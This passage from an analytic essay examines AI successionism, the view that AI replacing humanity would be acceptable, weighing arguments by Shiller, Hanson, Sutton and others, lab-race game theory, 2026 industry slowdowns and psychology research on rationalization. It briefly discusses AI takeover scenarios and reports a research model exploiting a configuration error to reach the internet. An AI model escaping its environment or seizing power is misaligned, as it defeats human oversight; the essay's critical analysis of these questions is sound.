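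Another commenter defends Faggella but says he speaks only for his own reading. He takes *potentia* to mean that life should become more complex in a way that respects each human's individuality. On this reading, Faggella questions whether humans must stay in charge but doesn't assume that AIs will take their place. The commenter wants humanity to spend a long time thinking about what should come next. This position is milder than the podcast's own description. According to The Trajectory's *The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial*, the podcast is about what comes "after man" and how people should define and create a worthy successor.

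### Dread and personal gain

The simplest answer to the coping explanation is that successionists feel no dread, so they have nothing to cope with. Hanson's article supports this. He opens it by complaining, at 63, that the future he grew up expecting has not arrived, and he blames people's fear of nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other technologies. In 2023 he thought that AIs were at least decades from being able to do most of today's jobs. He doesn't sound as if he was trying to accept his own replacement. Shiller guessed in 2017 that AI equal to humans in every way would arrive by the end of the century, and he wanted humans to dwindle gradually after that, so he had little reason to fear for himself.

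Some people don't care very much about the human species. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* rejects successionism, yet feels no more attachment to a human civilisation ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. He expects neither to share his values especially closely. He wants to keep living but doesn't care about his lineage. If someone who rejects the view can feel this way, a successionist's indifference need not be a way of coping.

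Critics can reply that successful coping removes the dread, so someone who had talked himself into approval would report feeling fine. This is true, but it means that calm isn't evidence for either side. To show that a calm successionist had been coping, critics would need evidence that he was once afraid, such as an old letter or interview.

Many successionists can also say that they gain nothing from the view. Shiller defended replacement in a bioethics journal, and Hanson had left AI research thirty years before he wrote his article. Hanson says he is proud of the field's progress, and a bold forecast can bring a futurist attention, but neither motive involves excusing a dangerous job. Faggella is easier to suspect of self-interest, because he works as an AI market researcher and has built a podcast and a symposium around the idea of a worthy successor.

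Shiller's sincerity does not show that everyone who cites him is free of motivated reasoning. An engineer may repeat a disinterested philosopher's argument to ease his own conscience, so critics have to look at why the engineer adopted it.

Defenders also point out that Moravec and Minsky published versions of the idea decades before anyone could make a fortune from language models. Both men worked on intelligent machines, so they might still have wanted to think well of what they were making. But the machines of 1988 posed no danger to humanity, so they had little to feel guilty about. We can infer little from their example about why people hold the view today. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* says there are only a few successionists, but adds that their influence seems to be growing, especially among people who can affect how AI develops. Kulveit's theory would explain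 that pattern, but so would the fact that AI researchers spend more time than most people thinking about artificial minds.

### Attachment to one's own species

Shiller and Hanson think the people who want humanity to continue are the ones with a comfortable bias. Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally hesitate to accept his conclusion. But he argues that such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex, race or subculture, and that a fair reader should try to set them aside. He similarly calls ageing a tragedy that many people no longer feel because they are so used to it.

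Hanson's version concerns fear. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* quotes him as saying that people treat AIs as alien partly because they recoil from the idea of a metal mind, fear change, and know little about what future AIs will be like. He considers some fears of AI reasonable, but in Quillette he suggests that recent progress set off an instinctive fear of strangers by making human-level AI seem real. Kulveit also thinks the approach of human-level AI distorts people's judgement, but he expects it to make some of them welcome replacement. Both effects may be real, but neither writer measures them.

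Hanson's accusation depends mainly on his claim that people who worry about AI are wrong about how future AIs will differ from future humans. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs his argument. These people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts, and concludes that only favouritism towards their own group explains the extra fear.

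He supports it in Quillette by arguing that growth and innovation have long been fairly steady, and that experts predicted decades ahead when computers would beat people at chess. He adds that developers monitor and test AI agents in detail, so an agent would have to change suddenly and radically to try to kill everyone. He thinks people who fear this rely mainly on the fact that nobody can prove it impossible. But if AIs do become more dangerous than future humans, fearing them more is not prejudice.

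Shiller's accusation is harder to answer with forecasts, because he assumes that the AIs would be good. But favouring your own kind need not involve a mistake. A mother who saves her own child before a stranger's knows that the other child matters just as much. Declining to create AIs also differs from racism because it mistreats no one who exists, although Shiller would say that it passes up a much better world.

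*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* openly defends this kind of partiality, arguing that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humans are the best use of the universe. The commenter with the improved forest replies that AI companies could claim the same right to protect their business, and that AIs could claim it over everything else. He argues that if everyone simply pursues their own wishes, AI researchers will build powerful AI, which will then take over. He is right that partiality cannot settle a conflict between groups. People who want humanity to survive will also need rules that limit what AI companies may do to others, but they can want both survival and those rules without being biased.

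### The successor people want and the one they might get

Many successionists would also say that they want a worthy successor, not just any machine that takes over, so critics are attacking the wrong view. Kulveit answers that successionists often use a *motte-and-bailey* argument, in which they make the bold claim that the likely kinds of succession are good, then retreat when challenged to the modest claim that some succession might be desirable.

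Shiller's thesis applies only once people can design creatures whose lives are much better than human lives, and he does not claim that the systems AI companies are building will be such creatures. An engineer who cites Shiller to excuse building whatever comes next has added that claim.

Hanson gives reasons to expect the bold claim to be true, that the AIs people are now creating will inherit human values and count as our descendants. He may be wrong, but he defends that claim directly and doesn't use a more modest one to protect it.

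The objection is most serious for someone who talks about a worthy successor but shows no concern about unworthy ones. Faggella says that some AIs would deserve to inherit the future, which implies that others would not. Someone who believes this should object to a powerful AI that nobody has reason to think conscious or kind, and should say what evidence would change their mind. If they approve of every new system anyway, their conditions have no effect on which systems they approve. A practical test of how seriously successionists take the conditions they set is whether they fund research into them.

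*AI Successors Worth Creating?* gives a reason to doubt that a good successor would arise by accident. In the usual accounts of how AI might destroy humanity, a very powerful system that probably feels nothing pursues a goal that people gave it, but in a way they never intended. For example, it might infect everyone with cancer to find a cure faster. Its makers would have designed it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities people would want in a successor.

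### How many philosophers endorse it

In the discussion below *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit claims that almost no philosophers endorse successionist views. Published papers are one way to check this. In the essay itself, he also says that arguments for AI's moral status often avoid hard questions, such as what would make AIs morally valuable, who has the right to decide, and whether replacement should go ahead if people don't agree to it.

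Shiller is a clear exception. He may be wrong, but he considers the obvious objections. He lists the qualities that would make artificial minds valuable, and he says that nobody should impose replacement on people who do not want it. He says sceptics can resist his argument by denying that people could build such minds or ever know that they had, which he considers very reasonable. They can also argue that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that people owe little to future generations. He accepts that readers might find his conclusion so implausible that they reject one of his assumptions.

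Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça also write about artificial successors in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), but they don't welcome extinction. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They propose successors only as a fallback, in case a catastrophe such as climate change makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. These would be AI systems with human knowledge and human-like ways of behaving, rather than copies of particular people's minds.

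The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether artificial successors could have any value. In their reply, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) accept that intrinsic value may require sentience, the capacity to feel, but argue that successors without it could still be useful. Such successors could bear witness to what humans had done and try to bring consciousness back, either in machines or by repeating the natural processes that first produced conscious life on Earth. Lavazza and Vilaça also cite a study in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like human participants in tests of personality, trust and cooperation. They take this as a reason to doubt that artificial successors would be categorically different from humans. But a chatbot trained on human writing could give human-like answers without feeling anything, so the study does little to show whether successors would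 have intrinsic value.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* is more sceptical of successors that feel nothing. It asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who could write or play the piano brilliantly. A world of unconscious AIs making great discoveries would have the same problem, because nobody would enjoy or even notice the discoveries. The commentary is much more open to successors that are conscious and inherit humanity's better qualities. It also suggests that people might do better to spend the money on preventing extinction.

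Other philosophers want to create artificial beings without replacing people. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That gives people a reason to create artificial offspring alongside natural ones.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça also responds to Émile Torres's work on extinction through superintelligence, and he thinks Torres's argument needs correcting in several places. But someone can find fault with an argument against extinction and still oppose extinction, as Vilaça's work with Lavazza shows.

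These few papers mostly support the claim about numbers, though they are not a survey of the profession. Only Shiller argues that humanity should choose to disappear even if it could survive, and he attaches strict conditions. Hanson, an economist, makes the bolder claim that the AIs people are now building will be fitting heirs.

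## Is replacement inevitable, and what follows if it is?

The AI company employee who told Teslo that nobody could now stop superintelligence did not need Hanson's or Shiller's arguments to accept rule by AI. His calm is sensible if he is right, since dread would only spoil the time people have left. But if he is wrong, he has given up on something he might have helped to prevent, and each person in his position who does the same makes replacement a little more likely. Critics and successionists could agree about how he feels and still disagree about whether he is being reasonable.

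Resignation makes sense only if replacement is inevitable, meaning that its probability stays about the same whatever people do. People can still have reason to act when replacement is merely likely. Critch thinks humanity will probably not survive AI but still asks people to improve its chances, much as a doctor might urge a heavy smoker to quit.

### Sutton's four premises

In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. He gave his reasons for thinking it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

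1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Patel accepted both the premises and the conclusion. But if augmented humans end up in charge, AI has not replaced humanity, at least according to people who hope to be augmented. At most, Sutton has shown that people as they are now will lose control, not that they will die out.

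Sutton is right that humanity is disunited, but people could restrain AI without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach because a country might expect to dominate the others by breaking it, which no country expected from breaking the ozone agreement. Still, it might need to cover only the few companies and countries that can train the most powerful systems. Kulveit adds that humanity may become better at acting together, and he thinks the trend points that way. That is debatable, but Sutton's argument depends on coordination staying weak until someone has built superintelligence.

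Sutton would also prefer central control to stay weak. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he recommends decentralised cooperation and opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety". He can consistently predict what he also hopes for, but if people took his advice, they would be helping to make his premise true.

The premise about understanding intelligence includes no date. Sutton once put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Those odds leave a fair chance that people will have many years to prepare. Companies might also build superintelligence without understanding it. Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of designing an intelligence whose workings they understand,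 while Patel worried about giving so much power so fast to "entities we don't fully understand". If Patel's worry is justified, succession could happen without the understanding that Sutton thinks people should be proud of.

Whether researchers stop at human-level intelligence depends on whether anyone can make them, so this premise adds little to the one about disunity. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Nobody has adopted such limits, but the two men evidently think companies could.

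The claim that intelligence brings power has some support, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. The link is much weaker among humans, and the cleverest people seldom run countries. Sutton can answer that the gap between people and superintelligence would be far larger than the gaps between people. But an intelligent system uses the power it gains to pursue whatever goals it has, so if AIs reliably pursue their owners' goals, the owners become more powerful. Power would pass to the AIs themselves only if alignment failed or people gave AIs goals of their own. Over a long enough time, one such AI might become more powerful than all the obedient ones. Perhaps Sutton has this in mind, but people would have many opportunities to intervene first.

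### Technology as a stream

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a broader kind of determinism. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, and that someone invents it soon after it becomes possible. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the language model in 2022.

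These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. But nobody was trying to hold back aluminium or the telephone, so the cases aren't evidence of what happens when most of the people who could invent something decide not to.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, also thinks the history of AI depended on people's choices. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have made more money by keeping it secret. Drago believes such choices brought general AI decades closer. Barnett and colleagues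 could say that others would eventually have done the same, but this would concede that people have a lot of control over when a technology arrives.

Technologies that people did try to stop make a better test. Barnett and colleagues think restraint works only when something else would do nearly as well. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent exception of human cloning by saying it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages,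 but cannot do without it.

Drago complains that the theory can't be refuted, because it treats any technology that people gave up as one that wasn't decisive. That is only partly fair, because people can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it would bring benefits, and by both tests AI looks hard to resist. But the conclusion is that people can't resist such a technology forever, and fifty years of resistance wouldn't refute that, because the technology could still arrive in the fifty-first.

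The concession about delay also matters more than Barnett and colleagues suggest. If researchers need twenty more years to learn how to make AI safe, a delay that long could decide whether humanity survives. Demanding successionists would also have reason to want it.

Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks they wouldn't need to recruit if they truly believed automation was inevitable, and compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. A good answer is that the recruiting is meant to make automation come sooner. But if hiring engineers can speed up automation, engineers can also delay it by refusing to join.

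Their claim of inevitability also covers only the automation of jobs. They argue that a robot able to clean a room alone will beat a person with a better vacuum cleaner, because a factory can make a thousand such robots and send them to a thousand rooms. Even if this held for every job, people could still own the robots, elect governments and decide what the robots are for, though it might be difficult to keep that control once nobody needed their work.

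### From "it will happen" to "it is good"

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so he doesn't claim that whatever is inevitable is good. He also said it felt to him like "a choice" whether to celebrate AIs as humanity's offspring or be horrified by them. The abstract of his talk is less careful, calling AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability cannot justify embracing something. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that is no reason to welcome it. Sutton also sees a progression from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed minds, and perhaps this is his reason for embracing AI. But a later stage isn't better just because it came later.

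Psychologists have studied whether people come to like what they expect. Liking something because it is expected would be a mistake in reasoning even if everyone did it. Barnett and colleagues avoid this mistake by arguing first that full automation is inevitable and then, separately, that it is desirable because it could bring medical cures, longer lives and an end to chronic pain. Their case for hurrying rests entirely on those benefits, so it gives no reason to hurry to a reader who doubts them or thinks they would be just as great if they came later and more safely.

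Even if some AI is bound to prevail, it still matters which one. Patel pressed Sutton on this, saying that the next generation will certainly take over from this one, but we would worry about handing it power if we expected it to be Nazis. He added that a Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was ruining the country should have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to control it and doubted that there are universal values to teach an AI.

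If some AI is certain to take charge, people have even more reason to work on what it will be like, because that is the only part they can still affect. Similarly, a voter who cannot stop an election can still care who wins. Believing that replacement is inevitable therefore does not support successionists who ask little of the AI that replaces us.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He may mean only that nobody should use force against individuals. But if he means that humanity as a whole has to agree to succession, then humanity must be able to refuse, so succession isn't inevitable.

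### How an expectation can make itself true

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). To see how a belief can fulfil itself, suppose two labs are close to building an AI that neither knows how to control. Each can wait for better safety methods or race ahead. The best result for each lab is that both wait, because even the winner of a race might lose control of its AI. The worst is to wait while the other races. The numbers are the values a lab places on each result.

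| | The other lab waits | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 1 |

If a lab thinks the other will wait with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from waiting and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from racing. Waiting is better when *p* is more than one half. At 60 per cent, waiting yields 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both labs wait. At 40 per cent, waiting yields 1.6 and racing 1.8, so both race. The labs want the same things in both cases, and their actions confirm their expectations. If enough respected people announce that nobody can stop the race, they may lower each lab's trust in the other from 60 per cent to 40 and make their prediction come true.

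Confidence helps only if labs prefer waiting together to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even if each fully trusts the other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position in July. The labs would then need something to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing would be enough, because racing would then be worth 3 against a lab that waits and −1 against one that races, both worse than waiting.

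Trust also becomes harder as the number of labs grows. If each of ten labs has an independent 90 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that all ten wait is only about 35 per cent. Formal models of AI races also allow for degrees of caution, but an example with two labs is enough to show that "everyone will race" can be true because people believe it.

### Technologies that people held back

The AI researcher Katja Grace collected examples of restraint in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although these infections kill about half a million people a year. Grace also points out that hardly anyone has tried to clone or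 genetically enhance people, even though no treaty among the leading countries forbids it.

The vaccine case counts against the idea that people never forgo something valuable, but a vaccine does not help one country defeat another. Nuclear weapons do, and countries have shown only partial restraint with them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But none of the major powers has given them up, and a single country with a superintelligence it could not control might endanger everyone. Past restraint is therefore better evidence that people can slow AI down or limit who builds it than that they can prevent it altogether.

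### The pauses of 2026

In a January 2026 passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei argued that people stand to gain so much money and power from AI that they will struggle to restrain it at all.

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed in July by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asked only for the ability to slow down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. The signatories had evidently not accepted that the pace is beyond human control, though they also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

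OpenAI briefly slowed down alone. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it covered. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

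Amodei had by then changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. In the two-lab example, an announcement like this could raise each lab's trust in the other. But making it required very little of the companies. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new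 capabilities from the public. A company that only delays a release can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Two days after Amodei's essay, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House to police themselves. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

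For now, Trump's refusal supports Sutton's premise about disunity, but it was one government's decision, and many voters would prefer a different one. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites a September survey of 2,140 American adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, so commercial pressure evidently didn't rule out a delay, although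 a company that had just raised $81.3 billion could afford one more easily than most.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary delays are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) opens with his view that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the costs and start-ups could not. Sacks may be right about who would benefit, but a law that favoured large companies could still slow them down. Eleven weeks after the September essay, there were no new laws, according to Ya Libnan.

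The pauses show that competition does not prevent a leading company from stopping briefly. They are much weaker evidence that companies could stop for years. A lab that is months ahead can lose two weeks and keep its lead. OpenAI also used its pauses to make further training safer, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that people can delay a technology but not forgo it. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year but had not verified the company's repairs.

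Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Extending it while a rival trains a stronger model would be far better evidence of lasting restraint than anything a company did in 2026.

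## Do people come to favour what they think inevitable or what they are building?

The coping explanation assumes that people come to welcome what they think is inevitable, even though inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something. The self-justification explanation assumes that people come to approve of whatever they have chosen to work on. Psychologists have tested both tendencies in experiments, but they asked people about elections, university fees and phone bans, not AI.

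### Liking what seems likely

People tend to say they want the events they expect. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) cites earlier studies that found correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 between how likely people thought an event was and how desirable they found it. These correlations don't show whether people come to like what they expect or expect what they already like. Successionists could do either. For example, someone who finds artificial minds wonderful may be quick to believe that they will take over.

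Kay and colleagues tested this by changing what people expected. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly by experts, that ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate higher when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party, though the evidence that Democrats did this for Bush was weak. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

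In another study, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing. Students who read about a very large increase minded it less when it was more likely. Those who read about a very large cut found it less attractive when it was less likely. When the change was very small, its likelihood made no difference. The researchers concluded that people adjust their preferences in this way only when they care about the outcome.

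These studies support the coping explanation better than any other experiments discussed here, because the students and voters had nothing to feel guilty about. The students hadn't set the fees, and no single voter could decide the election. But the forecasts only shifted people's ratings and didn't reverse their preferences. The students still preferred fee cuts to increases, and Republicans still strongly preferred Bush. Someone who went from dreading an AI takeover to being resigned to it would have shifted in the same way, but would not be a successionist.

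The forecasts in the election study may also have influenced people by telling them what other voters thought. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in the fees study by attributing the estimate to the university's trustees. In both studies, groups with different expectations gave different ratings, but neither study followed the same people over time, so they don't show how long the difference lasted.

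### Certain changes and merely likely ones

People often resist a threatened loss instead of accepting it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the response depends on whether the loss is certain. They told 76 undergraduates that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students read nothing more, some read that the new limits would definitely take effect, and others read that the limits would probably take effect but still needed a majority vote from officials. Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those told the limits were certain liked them more, while those told they were only likely tended to like them less. Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

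A larger experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, which would not affect them. When the American ban was certain, people said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject it, they said it mattered more. The Indian ban had neither effect, so people were probably not just inferring from the government's decision that the ban was sensible.

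These results fit both the resigned AI company employee whom Teslo met and Critch, who expects the worst but still asks people to help prevent it. But they are hard to reconcile with the fees study, in which students minded a large increase less when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely, although it was still uncertain. Perhaps people defend a freedom more fiercely than their money. If so, psychologists would need to know whether replacement by AI feels more like losing a freedom or losing money before they could predict how someone who thinks it very likely will react.

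Kristin Laurin later studied what happens when a change that people already expect takes effect, in three field studies published as *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). She surveyed San Franciscans about a ban on plastic water bottles, smokers in Ontario about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and Americans about Donald Trump's presidency. The bottle survey was small, with 29 people before the ban and 50 after it, and those who answered afterwards were more favourable, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The same article reports that 127 Ontario smokers answered a follow-up survey just before the law took effect and 121 answered it just after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the smokers who answered afterwards recalled having smoked less in the forbidden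 places than they had originally reported, while those who answered beforehand did not change their accounts.

The Trump study is the most informative, because Laurin questioned the same 621 people twice before the inauguration and once in the three days after it. People whose attitudes changed were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. Even people who had preferred another candidate or thought Trump performed badly at the inauguration tended to warm to him. Laurin's evidence suggested that Trump's presidency had started to feel real to people. If that is why they warmed to him, people who use unreleased AI models at work might warm to AI's rise earlier than the public, because it already feels real to them. Approval would then grow with closeness to AI, as Kulveit predicts, even if they felt no guilt.

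Opinion doesn't always move this much when a policy takes effect. *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, whereas the Supreme Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage led to a smaller shift.

### Justifying what one has done

The self-justification explanation is about people's own conduct. Cushman notes in *Rationalization is rational* that people often come to believe the reasons they invent for something they have already done.

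Psychologists have mostly studied this tendency through *induced compliance*, in which they get people to do something that conflicts with their opinions and then measure whether the opinions change. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write a short essay in favour of them. The experimenter tells some students to write it but reminds others that they are free to refuse. According to the standard theory, students who felt free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and reduce it by becoming more favourable to higher fees.

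Many small experiments seemed to confirm this. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had only ten people in each group but found a very large effect, with a Cohen's *d* of 2.40. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, and two reviews of induced-compliance studies had put the average effect at 0.51 and 0.81. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) based its test on the 1983 experiment.

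Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and fixed their main analyses before collecting data. In most laboratories, the essay argued for higher fees. A comparison group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university. In all but two laboratories, students had given their opinions in a survey at least a week earlier. The averages below exclude students who guessed the purpose of the study or did not meet its other conditions.

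| | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse an essay against their own view | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Told to write an essay against their own view | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Free to refuse an essay on other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but their opinions changed no more than those of students who followed instructions (*d* = −0.03). Writing in favour of the policy made students slightly more favourable to it than writing about something else did (*d* = 0.26), but on average they still strongly opposed it.

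Students who wrote about other policies also became a little more favourable to higher fees. Everyone in the study had read that a university committee was investigating a substantial increase, so this could be another case of people coming to favour what seems likely. But people sometimes answer a question differently the second time, and the study had no comparison group of students who hadn't heard about the committee to rule this out.

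Students who argued against their own opinions reported more discomfort and inner conflict, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least, which is odd if discomfort drives people to change their minds. Perhaps students with the strongest objections both felt worse and held out longer. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of discomfort, and that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

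### The dispute over the failed replication

Some researchers argued that the replication had not given dissonance theory a fair test, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds to their objections. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues suggested that modern consent forms make everyone feel free. They also reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more after arguing against their own view.

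Sleegers and colleagues accept that their replication does not disprove dissonance theory. But they found nine earlier studies that were reported as support for the theory even though people in the low-choice group had felt even freer than in the replication. They also doubt that feeling free caused the larger changes in opinion. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may both feel less free while arguing for them and be harder to persuade. Most of the roughly one hundred earlier studies they list had fewer than 25 people in each group, and none had a preregistered analysis plan. Small studies often exaggerate effects, especially if journals are more likely to publish striking results.

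The replication removes much of the experimental support for an important step in the self-justification explanation. Critics say that AI engineers have a special need to approve of replacement because they chose their jobs and can't blame anyone else. If choice makes no difference, an engineer who feels free to leave should be no more inclined to approve than one who feels trapped. People who spend their days explaining why AI will be wonderful may still come to believe it, whether or not they feel guilty. If so, recruiters and public speakers at AI companies should become more enthusiastic than engineers who hardly discuss the subject.

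Sleegers and colleagues also worry that dissonance theory may be impossible to refute, because people can relieve discomfort in many ways, such as deciding that the matter is trivial or blaming their unease on something else. The charge that successionism is motivated reasoning has the same weakness. If critics can say that a calm successionist has relieved the discomfort, an anxious one is still trying to, and an engineer who rejects successionism has found another excuse, then no behaviour could count against the charge. To make it testable, critics need to predict who will become a successionist and when.

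Ziva Kunda argued in her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to convince an impartial observer. So an engineer who wants to believe that extinction is fine still needs an argument for it. Kulveit's account meets this condition, because he says that philosophy and older ideas supply such arguments. If Kunda was right, a successionist who learns that his favourite argument fails and can't find another should become less confident, even if he wants the conclusion as much as before.

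### From university fees to human extinction

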